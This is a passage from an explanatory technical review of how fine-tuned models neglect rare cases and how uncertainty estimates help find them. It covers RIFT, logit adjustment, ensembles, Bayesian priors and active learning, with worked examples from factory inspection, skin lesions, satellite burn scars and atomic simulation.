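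They also separated the effect of having few examples from that of being outnumbered. Rare rules always made up 5% of the training samples, so the model saw about the same number of rare examples each time. Common rules made up 5%, 20% or 80%, giving common-to-rare ratios of 1, 4 or 16 to 1. But the share left for other rules fell from 90% to 15%, so a model trained at 16 to 1 also saw less variety, which could make it worse at learning how rules differ.

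### How much better a rare explanation must fit

Xiao and colleagues also propose a method, RIFT, that makes the preference for common rules an explicit setting. It predicts each object's next position from its last two:

next position = 2p_t − p_{t−1} + b + Az

The first two terms continue the motion at constant speed, so an object that moved from 10 cm to 12 cm would go on to 14 cm. The network supplies a general correction b and a matrix A, which both depend on the current state of the scene. The vector z describes the rule and stays the same throughout. In the demonstration, everything in the equation except z can be observed or computed, so RIFT can solve for the rule that best explains the motion.

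A short demonstration may not contain enough collisions to determine z completely. RIFT therefore keeps a collection of reference rules from training. For each reference e, it finds a rule that fits the demonstration well while staying close to the reference, and computes a cost E_e that combines the remaining error with the distance from the reference. It then picks the reference with the lowest value of:

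E_e − τ log n_e

Here n_e is the number of times the reference's environment appeared in training. A rare explanation wins over a common one only if its advantage in fit exceeds a threshold:

E_common − E_rare > τ log(n_common / n_rare)

With τ = 1, the threshold is 0 for a ratio of 1, 1.39 for a ratio of 4 and 2.77 for a ratio of 16. Suppose the common rule has a loss of 7 and the rare one a loss of 5. At 16 to 1, the rare rule's advantage of 2 is below the threshold, so the common rule wins. If the developer lowers τ to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.39 and the rare rule wins. The developer can change τ without retraining the network.

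This is a form of Bayes' rule. If the costs behave like negative log-likelihoods, an advantage of 2.77 means that the demonstration is 16 times as likely under the rare rule, which exactly cancels the common rule's higher prior probability. Setting τ = 1 is therefore appropriate if common rules are also 16 times as frequent in use, and τ = 0 if all rules are equally likely. Setting τ to zero everywhere would make RIFT choose rare rules too often when a demonstration is ambiguous.

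This choice matters less when there is more evidence. The rare rule's cost advantage can grow with every informative collision, while the threshold stays the same. If each collision added 1 to that advantage, three would be enough to pass the threshold at 16 to 1. Xiao and colleagues found that RIFT was less sensitive to the frequency setting when it was given the full six-second demonstration.

### What the TailWorld results establish

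The table gives the average distance between predicted and true positions, over all predicted frames and at the last frame.

| Method | 2D, all frames | 2D, last frame | 3D, all frames | 3D, last frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 9.0 cm | 13.9 cm | 9.9 cm | 12.1 cm |
| MaNGO | 17.7 cm | 34.9 cm | 20.8 cm | 37.7 cm |
| CoPhyNet | 19.0 cm | 39.8 cm | 20.2 cm | 41.7 cm |
| GEPS | 22.0 cm | 49.9 cm | 19.2 cm | 32.6 cm |
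| CoDA | 26.1 cm | 52.4 cm | 19.3 cm | 39.1 cm |
| NCF | 29.9 cm | 55.5 cm | 17.7 cm | 39.2 cm |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 43.8 cm | 64.0 cm | 58.7 cm | 75.7 cm |
| Wan2.2 | 46.9 cm | 63.3 cm | 68.6 cm | 117.0 cm |

RIFT's average error was roughly half that of the best competitor in both settings. It also had the lowest velocity errors, but GEPS did better on momentum in 2D and marginally better on kinetic energy in 3D. Cosmos and Wan are large pretrained video models that Xiao and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, so their errors may reflect unfamiliar scenes more than a preference for common rules.

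The table compares accuracy over the whole test and doesn't isolate rare rules. More direct evidence comes from a rare-rule example in which MaNGO's prediction moved towards the common-rule path after the collision, while RIFT's stayed close to the true one. In another test, Xiao and colleagues kept the starting point fixed and changed only the demonstration. RIFT's predictions moved in the right direction in every valid 2D case. Without a demonstration, RIFT did worse than the competing methods, but with a short one it outperformed those shown at each training ratio.

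These results are stronger evidence for using the demonstration to infer the rule than for the frequency term. When Xiao and colleagues removed parts of RIFT one at a time, performance fell most when RIFT no longer updated the rule to fit the demonstration. Much of RIFT's lead may therefore come from better inference about motion, which would help with common rules too.

### Unknown frequencies and missing features

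RIFT and ordinary logit adjustment both require the frequency of each case in the training data, and any error in that frequency directly affects the result. If a developer believes the source factory's fault rate was 1 in 1,000 parts when it was actually 1 in 10,000, the adjusted odds of a fault will be about ten times too low.

For a model pretrained on captioned web images, there may be no usable count of how often each class appears. The same animal may appear under several names or in pictures whose captions don't mention it. The estimate in *Generalized Logit Adjustment* avoids counting but needs labelled examples of the rare classes, which are the hardest to collect. An extended version of that work reports that estimates can carry over between related models. An estimate made with one version of CLIP improved another version's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.1%. Reusing an estimate saves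 repeating the work for each model, but the first estimate still needs suitable data.

The model's average predictions can be used in place of unknown frequencies, but they have to be compared with the true rate where the model is used. If a model gives local parts an average fault probability of 0.1% and 0.1% of them are faulty, its overall rate needs no correction. If the average is 0.01%, the model underestimates the fault rate, but the average alone can't show whether it learned the wrong rate or fails to recognise the faulty parts.

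In the second case, no adjustment will help much. If cracked and sound parts have identical features, as in the earlier example, they still get identical scores. Even when the features differ, logit adjustment with two classes shifts every part's score by the same amount, so the parts stay in the same order. Before adjusting anything, a developer can rank a labelled sample by the model's fault score. If the faulty parts are spread evenly through the list, the developer needs better features or another measurement.

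## Estimating the uncertainty of a fine-tuned model

Logit adjustment gives every part the same correction, so an operator can't use it to decide which parts to check again. That decision requires an uncertainty estimate for each case. The model's own probability could serve as that estimate, but fine-tuning can make it unreliable. In *C-LoRA*, Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025) warn that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune language models with less compute, often produces overconfident predictions when examples are scarce. According to *Bayesian low-rank adaptation for large language models* (2023), large language models seem reasonably well calibrated after pretraining but poorly calibrated after instruction fine-tuning, which trains them to follow requests.

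A single probability also can't distinguish noise in the data from lack of knowledge. Most of the methods in this section therefore measure how much several models, or several versions of one model, disagree.

### Splitting uncertainty into noise and disagreement

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. For an event with probability p, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

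It is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. When an ensemble's members each give their own probability, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

Expected entropy is the average of the members' entropies, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the expected entropy. It is zero when the members agree and grows as they disagree, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table applies the formula to four machine parts.

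| Members' fault probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Half 5%, half 95% | 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Four at 0.1%, one at 20% | 4.1% | 0.25 bits | 0.15 bits | 0.09 bits |
| All 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.01 bits | 0 bits |

The top two parts have the same average rating, but more training data would probably help only with the one on which the members disagree. The part for which one member in five detects signs of a fault has far lower total entropy than the part that every member rates at 50%, but higher mutual information. If the part in the bottom row is faulty, neither measure can distinguish it from a sound one.

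When there are only two possible answers, total entropy is of little use for finding missed faults. It rises with the fault probability up to 50%, so ranking the parts below 50% by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by fault probability. Ranking them by mutual information can give a different order.

Neglecting a rare event also lowers the entropy of the model's prediction, so the model looks more certain while underestimating the event's probability. For example, a part with the suspicious sensor pattern has a correct fault probability of 9.1%, which gives an entropy of 0.44 bits. If the model uses the other factory's fault rate, the probability falls to 1.0% and the entropy to 0.08 bits.

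### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Developers make an ensemble's members differ by starting each one from different random weights or by training each one on a bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample consists of examples drawn at random from the training set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. A given example is missing from about 37% of these samples. If the training data contain only one example of a certain crack, more than a third of the members train without it, and they may disagree with the rest about similar cracks. If there are ten examples, almost every member trains on at least one. Bootstrapping therefore tends to produce the most disagreement about rare cases, but each member learns from only about 63% of the available faults.

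Training five copies of a large model costs about five times as much as training one. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) uses a cheaper design, in which the members share one fixed pretrained language model and differ only in their LoRA weights. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a pretrained weight matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and B and A have an inner dimension of eight, then B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W₀.

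Monte Carlo dropout gets several answers from one model. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Developers normally stop using it when training ends, but in Monte Carlo dropout they keep it on and run the same input through the network several times, so each run uses a slightly different network.

In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Mobiny, Singh and Nguyen (2019) used this method to classify images of skin lesions. Their best network, pretrained on the ImageNet photographs, reached 83.59% accuracy when they averaged ten runs, compared with 81.35% for the standard version. Ten runs took less than 100 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer. The other two networks they tested needed 18 and 27 runs to reach their best accuracy. Using dropout in the earliest layers made predictions worse.

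The amount of disagreement depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. So an uncertainty of 0.3 from one network may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, even if both rank cases well.

### A range for every weight

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight's single value with a distribution of plausible values. It draws several sets of weights and compares the resulting predictions, much as an ensemble does. Calculating the distribution exactly is impossible for networks of practical size, so developers approximate it.

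Variational inference gives each weight a mean and a spread, and adjusts both during training to maximise:

average log-likelihood of the target data − KL(weight distribution, prior)

The KL divergence measures how far the weight distribution has moved from the prior. *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2025) centres this prior on weights learned from plentiful data from experiments on round tubes. The fine-tuned model predicts critical heat flux in rectangular channels, for which there are few measurements. Critical heat flux is a limit on how much heat a surface can pass to boiling water. Each draw of weights gives a predicted value and a predicted spread. The variation among the predicted values is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and the predicted spread is the aleatoric part.

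Bayesian fine-tuning can take little more time than standard fine-tuning. *Variational Visual Question Answering* (2025) applies variational inference to models that answer questions about images. It reports that, in several models, this at least halved calibration error compared with AdamW, a standard optimiser, without reducing accuracy or significantly increasing training time.

The Laplace approximation estimates the spread of plausible weights after ordinary training by measuring how sharply the loss rises around the best weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well, and its plausible range is narrow. *Bayesian low-rank adaptation for large language models* applies this method to the LoRA weights of LLaMA2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, and reports much better calibration on six common-sense reasoning tasks.

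The Laplace approximation also shows why rare cases ought to look uncertain. Take the earlier penalty towards pretrained weights, which counts as much as m₀ examples, and a weight that m target examples affect. The share of the prior variance that remains after training is:

m₀ / (m + m₀)

With m₀ = 100, a weight that matters for 10,000 sound parts keeps 1% of its prior variance, while one that matters only for ten cracked parts keeps 91%. A prediction that relies on the second weight should therefore vary much more between draws.

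This argument holds only if the rare case relies on weights that common cases don't determine. If a crack activates the same weights as a sound part, the estimated uncertainty will be as low for the crack as for the sound part. The prior must also be wide enough. If the developer allows only tiny changes to the pretrained weights, 91% of the prior variance is still tiny, so the model neglects the crack and its estimated uncertainty stays low.

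### Distance from the training data

A developer can also use the network's features to measure how far a new case lies from the training data. This takes one run and no second model. The developer stores the features of the training examples, or the centres of groups of similar examples, and measures the distance from each new case to the nearest one.

Distance can detect an unfamiliar input even when every model gives the same confident answer. But it doesn't reliably measure difficulty, because some unfamiliar inputs are easy and some familiar ones are hard. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) examines ViLU, an uncertainty estimator that relies on fixed pretrained representations. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects, ViLU could not separate new kinds of object from new styles.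 CLIP's recognition can stay as good or improve on shifted images like these while the uncertainty estimates get worse.

However, if the feature extractor gives parts with hairline cracks the same features as sound parts, the distance from a cracked part to the nearest sound part is zero.

The methods differ considerably in cost:

| Method | Extra training | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Five full models | About five times that of one model | Five runs |
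| Five sets of LoRA weights | Five fine-tuning runs, but little extra storage | Five runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the model already uses dropout | Often ten or more runs |
| Variational inference | A second number for each weight | Several runs |
| Laplace approximation | A calculation after training | Usually several draws of the weights |
| Feature distance | One run over the training data | One run and a distance search |

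### Ensembles with one shared pretrained network

Sharing a pretrained network reduces the compute an ensemble needs, but it also limits how much its members can differ. If they all use the same frozen features, their disagreement reflects only uncertainty about the small heads on top, not about whether the features capture the information the task needs.

In the earlier example, ten of the 1,000 parts with identical features have a hairline crack. Five heads trained on different bootstrap samples would each give every part a crack probability of about 1%, typically varying by 0.3 percentage points between heads. The mutual information would be less than 0.001 bits, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be almost zero, even though a network with better features might identify all ten cracks.

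Members of a LoRA ensemble can differ a little more, because their added weights can change the features. But they all start from the same pretrained network, and a short fine-tuning run may not remove a blind spot they share.

Using different pretrained networks should help, but fine-tuning can make them more alike too. Chen and colleagues found that CLIP and OpenCLIP differed much less in their accuracy on each class after fine-tuning on the same images. Two models with equal accuracy on a class can still make different mistakes, though, so this result doesn't show whether the models in an ensemble would agree too much on individual cases.

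A developer can test for shared blind spots by counting the faults that every member misses. If five members each miss 40% of faults and their misses are independent, all five will miss about 1% of faults. If they have the same blind spots, all five will miss the same 40%. Real ensembles fall in between, partly because some faults are hard for any model. The best test therefore compares an ensemble whose members share a pretrained network with one whose members don't, using the same faults for both.

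### Discounting the source with a power prior

Disagreement between models that trust the same source can't show whether the source deserves that trust. A power prior expresses this doubt directly. It raises the likelihood of the source data to a power a between 0 and 1:

prior for the target ∝ (likelihood of the source data)ᵃ

At a = 1 the source counts in full, and at a = 0 it doesn't count at all. For a fault rate, this simply multiplies the source counts by a. In the earlier example, source records worth one fault and 999 sound parts held the estimate at 0.29% after inspectors found two faults in 20 target parts. At 1% of their weight, the records count as 0.01 faults and 9.99 sound parts:

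estimated rate = (0.01 + 2) / (10 + 20) = 6.7%

Discounting the prior raises the estimate's standard deviation from 0.17 to 4.5 percentage points. The full prior gave a low estimate and made it look precise. With the discounted prior, rates from well below 5% to above 10% remain plausible.

Discounting the source makes the estimates worse when the source is right. The table shows the estimates after two faults in 20 parts and after none. Its last row uses the earlier alternative, in which the analyst fully trusts the source but allows a 1% chance that the new factory is different.

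| Treatment of the source | Two faults in 20 | No faults in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.29% | 0.098% |
| 10% weight | 1.75% | 0.083% |
| 1% weight | 6.7% | 0.033% |
| No weight | 10% | 0% |
| Full weight, with a 1% chance of a difference | 7.9% | 0.10% |

If the true rate is 0.1%, most samples of 20 contain no faults, and the estimate with 1% weight is only a third of the true rate. The last row avoids this problem because the target data determine how much the source counts. Finding two faults makes it plausible that the factories differ, and finding none makes it less likely. But the analyst has to describe what a different factory might look like, which is easy for a single rate and hard for the weights of a network.

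Ignoring the source completely can also produce false certainty. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) shows this with a prior that adds no observations of its own. After one inspection that finds a fault, this prior gives an estimated fault rate of 100% with zero variance, while a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives 67%.

If a neural network has a bell-curve prior around its pretrained weights, raising that prior to a power of 1% makes the curve ten times as wide. A prior that counted as much as 100 examples then counts as much as one. A weight that matters for ten cracked parts moves 91% of the way to the value that best fits the target data, instead of 9%. With so few examples, that value may largely fit noise, so the developer should test several powers on held-out cases.

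Bon and colleagues say that fully Bayesian methods for transferring models are still emerging. A power prior reduces the weight of all source knowledge by the same factor. If the source has the wrong fault rate but useful information about the sensor pattern, replacing the rate and keeping the rest is better.

### Priors that favour uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

A prior can also describe how a model should behave on certain inputs. *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* (Rudner, Pan et al., 2025) proposes a fine-tuning prior that gives high probability to weights whose predictions are uncertain on inputs meaningfully different from the training data.

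An earlier method shows how such a prior works. In Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, the developer picks a set of inputs called context points, which need no labels. They may come from a related dataset or be altered training examples. During training, the developer minimises:

cross-entropy on the target data + (τ_f/2) Σ_k f_kᵀK⁻¹f_k + (τ_θ/2)‖θ‖²

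Here f_k lists the logits for class k at the context points. The middle term is a penalty that is smallest when all these logits are zero, which gives every class the same probability. With one context point and two classes, logits of 3 and −3 give one class a probability of 99.8%, while logits of 0.5 and −0.5 give it 73%. The penalty for the more confident prediction is 36 times as large. The setting τ_f controls the strength of this penalty, and τ_θ controls the usual penalty on large weights.

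The matrix K depends on how similar the context points' features are, and it discourages different logits for points with similar features. If two points have identical features of length 1, giving both a logit of 3 adds 6 to the sum, while giving one 3 and the other −3 adds 18.

The 2025 method combines an uncertainty-aware prior with variational inference. Rudner, Pan and colleagues tested it on image and text classification and report significant improvements in calibration, selective prediction and detection of semantic shift. Selective prediction means answering only when the model is sufficiently certain, and semantic shift includes cases such as an image of an object outside the classes the model learned. The results cover classification as a whole, so they don't show whether rare classes gained as much as common ones.

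The choice of context points determines where the model becomes uncertain. If the developer uses blurred pictures of undamaged parts, the model learns to be uncertain about blurred pictures, but it may still be confident when it sees a new kind of crack.

*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) presents MedCertAIn, a model that uses a chest X-ray and a series of clinical measurements to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. Some of its context points are corrupted records, for example with the measurements in reverse order or the X-ray blurred. Others are real patients' records in which the X-ray and measurements don't match well.

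To find these patients, a separate network turns each X-ray and each series of measurements into features, which training has made similar when both belong to the same patient. Lechuga López and colleagues then select patients whose similarity lies below:

average similarity − v × standard deviation

The values of v range from 1 to 2. If the similarities followed a bell curve, this would select 16% of patients at v = 1 and 2% at v = 2. An unusual combination of X-ray and measurements may well come from a rare condition, so choosing patients this way should suit rare cases better than corruption alone.

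MedCertAIn predicted deaths about as well as competing methods and did substantially better at selective prediction. To measure selective prediction, Lechuga López and colleagues ranked patients by entropy, removed the most uncertain ones step by step, and averaged the scores on those who remained. Since death is less common than survival, patients who die will often have higher entropy than those who clearly survive, so removing uncertain patients may leave a group with few deaths. A good average score therefore doesn't establish that the model predicts deaths well.

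Using real training patients as context points may also create a conflict, because the same patient provides both a label for the model to learn and a penalty for predicting that label confidently. If only a handful of patients have a rare condition, this penalty could weaken what the model learns about them.

Equal probabilities can also be a poor estimate. In the factory, a fully uncertain model would give an unfamiliar part a 50% chance of being faulty, although only 1 part in 1,000 fails. This estimate is useful for deciding to send the part to an inspector, but adding up the probabilities for 200 such parts would predict 100 faults. A developer who needs to forecast the number of faults should correct the probabilities using local data.

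*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* uses a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training data, so uncertainty rises for inputs far from the training data. It needs no outside context points because it simulates changes in the data by drawing small bootstrap samples from the training set. However, these samples contain only cases already in the training set.

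### Skin lesions: uncertainty and class size

The skin-lesion study tested whether a fine-tuned model is less certain about classes with fewer examples. Mobiny and colleagues used HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images in seven classes, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged probabilities. Average uncertainty fell strongly as the number of training images in a class rose. Vascular lesions were the exception, as the model was more certain about them than the small size of the class would suggest. They often have a distinctive red or purple colour, which may make them easy to recognise from few examples.

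Uncertainty also helped to find errors overall. Referring the most uncertain 25% of images to dermatologists raised the model's accuracy on the rest to 90%, and referring 40% raised it to 95%. But for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and dermatofibroma, a benign growth, uncertainty didn't differ significantly between wrong and correct predictions, and referring uncertain images didn't improve the model's performance on either class.

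Uncertainty can therefore be high on average for a class but still rank errors poorly within it. If a model gives every dermatofibroma an uncertainty of 0.6 and every common mole 0.1, the rare class has higher uncertainty, but the estimate doesn't show which dermatofibromas the model got wrong.

The finding has limits. Dermatofibroma is also a small class, so the significance test had few images for detecting a difference. Mobiny and colleagues gave rare classes more weight in the training loss, which may have changed the model's uncertainty on those classes as well as its accuracy. Their entropy measure also mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so some lesions may look uncertain because even an expert can't distinguish them in a photograph.

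### Burn scars in satellite images

In *SHRUG-FM*, Cohrs, Osika and colleagues (2025) combine several uncertainty estimates to decide when to trust the output of a model pretrained on satellite images and then adapted to a specific task. They tested this on the task of marking the pixels in an image that show land burnt by a wildfire. They kept a pretrained encoder frozen and trained only a decoder, which turns features into a map of burn scars.

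SHRUG-FM measures how far a new image is from the pretraining data, using both the original images and the encoder's features. In each case it sorts the pretraining images into 15 groups and compares the new image with the groups' centres. It also measures disagreement between decoders trained on bootstrap samples, or between repeated runs with dropout.

Cohrs and colleagues divided the burn-scar images into groups by characteristics such as elevation, pasture and river area. Groups that lay further outside the pretraining data tended to have lower F1 scores, which combine recall and precision. The model did worse in places with low elevation, little pasture or a large river area. Poor results clustered in the southeastern United States.

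These averages suggest that distance can identify kinds of landscape where the model performs badly, but they don't show how well distance ranks individual images. Cohrs and colleagues attribute the failures to the small number of such landscapes in the pretraining data, but they didn't pretrain again with more of them. River plains may also be harder to map for other reasons.

The disagreement measure removed many poor predictions and only a few good ones, but it missed a set of images with poor results in which the model had predicted no burn scar at all. SHRUG-FM averages the disagreement over the pixels that the model marks as burnt. If the model overlooks a scar completely, which is the clearest form of neglect, there are no such pixels and the method gives no warning.

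Cohrs and colleagues suggest averaging over a larger area by lowering the probability threshold for including a pixel. Suppose the decoders give a real scar an average probability of 20%, with individual estimates from 2% to 60%. A threshold of 50% excludes the scar, while a threshold of 10% includes it and reveals the decoders' disagreement. Lowering the threshold won't help if every decoder gives the scar a probability of 0.1%.

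A follow-up, *SHRUG-FM* (Cohrs, Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues, 2026), extends the tests to floods and landslides. As before, performance was worse on unusual inputs, and failures clustered in particular landscapes and climates. The uncertainty measures flagged many of the wrong predictions.

### Confident predictions on unseen subtypes

A new subtype of a known class is a harder test than an unfamiliar landscape, because it may mostly resemble the training data. For example, a part cracked through the middle can share nearly all its features with sound parts, even if the model was trained on many parts cracked near the edge. The operator gets no warning if the model confidently labels the new crack "sound", though a confident label of "cracked" does no harm.

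Confidence can increase as inputs move further from the training data. Suppose three ensemble members use a single feature x to recognise sound parts, and their logits for "sound" are 1.5x, 2x and 2.5x. At x = 1, within the training data, they give probabilities of 82%, 88% and 92%. At x = 5, far outside the training data, all three extrapolate the same trend and give probabilities above 99.9%. Their logits differ by up to 5, but their probabilities are almost identical, so the mutual information is close to zero.

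Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. Four used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, an ensemble with a loss designed to increase disagreement, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, which trains one network to predict its own uncertainty. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets, but none of the neural-network methods consistently gave high uncertainty for inputs far from the training data.

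The good calibration doesn't contradict this, because most test inputs are familiar, and poor uncertainty estimates for a few unusual ones hardly change calibration measured over the whole test set. Grefsrud and colleagues caution that their results may not hold beyond the three datasets they used. Their study also varied how far inputs were from the training data, but a new subtype can be rare without being far from that data.

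These results and the missed burn scars are reasons not to treat low uncertainty as evidence that a case is ordinary. High uncertainty is more useful because it often identifies cases worth checking, even if some are just noisy or unusual in style.

### Checking that rare errors rank high

Developers often test an uncertainty estimate by measuring how often a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores 50%. When errors on common cases outnumber errors on rare ones, this score can be high even if the estimate fails completely on the rare cases.

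Suppose a model checks 100,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty. It finds 60 faults, misses 40 and raises 400 false alarms. The uncertainty estimate ranks all the false alarms above every correct prediction, but the missed faults no better than chance. The overall score is still:

(400 × 100% + 40 × 50%) / 440 = 95%

The developer should therefore calculate the score separately for missed faults, where it would be 50%. To check whether rare errors rank above common ones, the developer can also pair each missed fault with each false alarm and count how often the missed fault has the higher uncertainty. In this example it would in almost none of the pairs, so anyone reviewing the most uncertain predictions first would see the false alarms long before most of the missed faults.

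For an inspection line, the most useful test excludes the 460 parts that have already raised an alarm, because inspectors will look at those anyway. The developer ranks the remaining 99,540 parts by uncertainty and counts the missed faults among the top 2,000, or however many extra parts the inspectors have time to check. A random 2,000 would contain about one of the 40 missed faults. If the top 2,000 contain 30, the estimate clearly helps, although the 95% interval for the share of missed faults found this way is 60% to 86%.

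The same test should compare simpler rankings, such as ranking by a single model's fault probability, which takes no extra computation. If ranking by the disagreement between five models doesn't find more missed faults than that, the additional models aren't worth the computation for this purpose.

Like an estimate of recall, these counts require labels for parts that the model passed, including the ones it was most certain about. Ruling out more than a few confident misses takes many inspections. If 3,000 randomly chosen parts from the most certain 50,000 contain no faults, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate in that group is about 0.1%, or 50 faults. Lowering the limit to ten faults takes about 15,000 inspections that find no faults.

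## Using uncertainty to find and label rare cases

Ranking parts by uncertainty can lead an inspector to faults that the model missed. Adding the inspector's findings to the training data can help the model recognise similar faults. Active learning repeats this process, using the model's uncertainty estimates to choose which cases someone labels next. It suits rare events because random labelling finds few of them, but it works well only if the rare cases are among the uncertain ones.

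### The active-learning loop

The developer starts with a small labelled set and fine-tunes a model on it. Each round then has five steps:

1. The model predicts an answer for each unlabelled case.
2. An uncertainty estimate, such as the disagreement between ensemble members, gives each prediction a score.
3. The software selects the cases that score above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones.
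4. An expert, an experiment or an exact calculation supplies the true answers.
5. The developer fine-tunes the model on the enlarged labelled set.

*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of atomic simulation and distinguishes two ways to run this loop. In pool-based learning, all the candidates exist from the start, so the software can compare them before choosing. In on-the-fly learning, they arrive one at a time, for example as the steps of a simulation. The simulation pauses when the uncertainty crosses the threshold and resumes once the model has learned from the true answer.

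### Choosing the threshold, batch size and stopping rule

A low uncertainty threshold uses up labels on cases the model already handles well, and a high one misses cases it gets wrong. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a test in which the score measured how far a new arrangement of atoms lay outside the training data, with values above 1 indicating extrapolation. Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of exact calculations from 3,712 to 397 and barely changed the typical error in the forces. However, the largest error rose at the highest threshold, so a developer who cares about rare events should check the largest errors as well as the average.

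With a fixed budget, no separate threshold is necessary. An inspector who has time for 500 parts takes the 500 most uncertain ones.

Small batches make better use of each label because the model learns from each batch before the next is selected, but they require more training rounds. Large batches can contain near-duplicates. If 200 parts carry the same scratch from one worn tool, all 200 may rank at the top, although ten labels would be enough to teach the model that scratch. Nair and Foppa (2026) warn in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science* that scoring cases one by one often gives a wrong estimate of how much each adds to a batch. A common remedy is to group similar candidates and take a few from each group.

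The loop usually stops when the budget runs out, accuracy reaches a target, or uncertainty stays below the threshold. None of these rules guarantees that the model has learned the rare cases. Chepkasov and colleagues discuss a battery electrolyte simulation in which two models had passed the usual checks but still paired lithium ions that should have stayed apart. Correcting this took several more rounds.

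A developer can also count the new rare cases found in each round. If a round turns up none, there may be few left, or the model may be confident about the ones it still gets wrong. Labelling a random sample of the model's most confident predictions helps to show which explanation is right.

### Exact calculations during a simulation

On-the-fly learning is well suited to atomic simulation. An interatomic potential is a model that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. The simulation uses these forces to move every atom a tiny distance, then recalculates them for the new positions. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, gives more accurate forces but is far slower, so researchers want to use it only for the steps that need it.

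Transition states are rare because they have higher energy than the stable arrangements on either side. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement relative to one with energy lower by ΔE is:

relative probability = exp(−ΔE / kT)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, kT is roughly 0.6 kcal/mol. An arrangement 3 kcal/mol above a stable one is therefore about 150 times less likely.

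Rensmeyer and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained potential while the simulation runs. They draw eight sets of weights from a Bayesian neural network centred on the pretrained weights and measure how much the eight predicted energies differ. If the estimated chance that the energy error exceeds a limit set by the user is above 5%, the method pauses the simulation to run a DFT calculation, adds the result to the training data and updates all eight networks. The simulation then takes its next step with the DFT forces.

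Turning disagreement into a probability of error requires calibration, but the run starts with only one labelled structure and has no validation set. The true error is known only for structures that triggered a DFT calculation. If the uncertainties became much too small, the DFT calculations would stop, and the run would get no new data for correcting the uncertainties.

Rensmeyer and colleagues therefore start with deliberately large uncertainties. They divide the predicted variance by a factor λ, whose average estimate is:

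λ = (a + n/2) / (b + nM/2)

Here n is the number of DFT calculations used for calibration, and M is the average of (actual error / disagreement)². The constants a and b set the starting value of λ. In the ethanol simulation below, a is 3 and b is 10, so λ starts at 0.3 and the standard deviation starts at 1.8 times the raw disagreement. If the errors are twice as large as the disagreement, M is 4 and λ settles near 0.25, which makes the standard deviation about twice the raw disagreement. In the simulation of CaZrS₃, actual errors were about twice the disagreement, so calibration was necessary.

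### Results for ethanol and two crystals

Rensmeyer and colleagues tested this method on three systems. Ethanol has three stable shapes, one called anti and two called gauche, and it switches between them at 300 kelvin. The crystal LaMnO₃ changes structure at about 750 kelvin, and the temperature in its simulation jumped from 300 to 800 kelvin and back. In the crystal CaZrS₃, protons jump between sulfur atoms. The table gives errors in kcal/mol.

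| System | Error limit | DFT calculations | Share above the limit | Typical error, fine-tuned | Typical error, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | 0.5 | 65 | 4.6% | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| LaMnO₃ | 6 | Under 100 | 4.5% | 2.35 | 10.83 |
| CaZrS₃, strict limit | 5 | 285 | 2.5% | 2.14 | 10.99 |
| CaZrS₃, loose limit | 15 | 31 | 3.2% | 6.77 | – |

The fourth column shows the model's errors on structures that triggered a DFT calculation, measured before the model learned from them. For ethanol and LaMnO₃, the typical errors come from other structures that the researchers recalculated as a check. The error exceeded the limit for one of 150 random ethanol structures and for 3.2% of 1,800 LaMnO₃ structures. The method therefore maintained the chosen accuracy in all three systems.

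It also over-sampled rare states. In the first three picoseconds of the ethanol simulation, transitions between the two gauche shapes took up about 5% of the time but triggered 10 of the 63 DFT calculations, or 16%. That is about three times their share, although ten calculations are too few for a precise figure. The 95% interval is about 1.7 to 5.2 times, assuming the calculations were independent.

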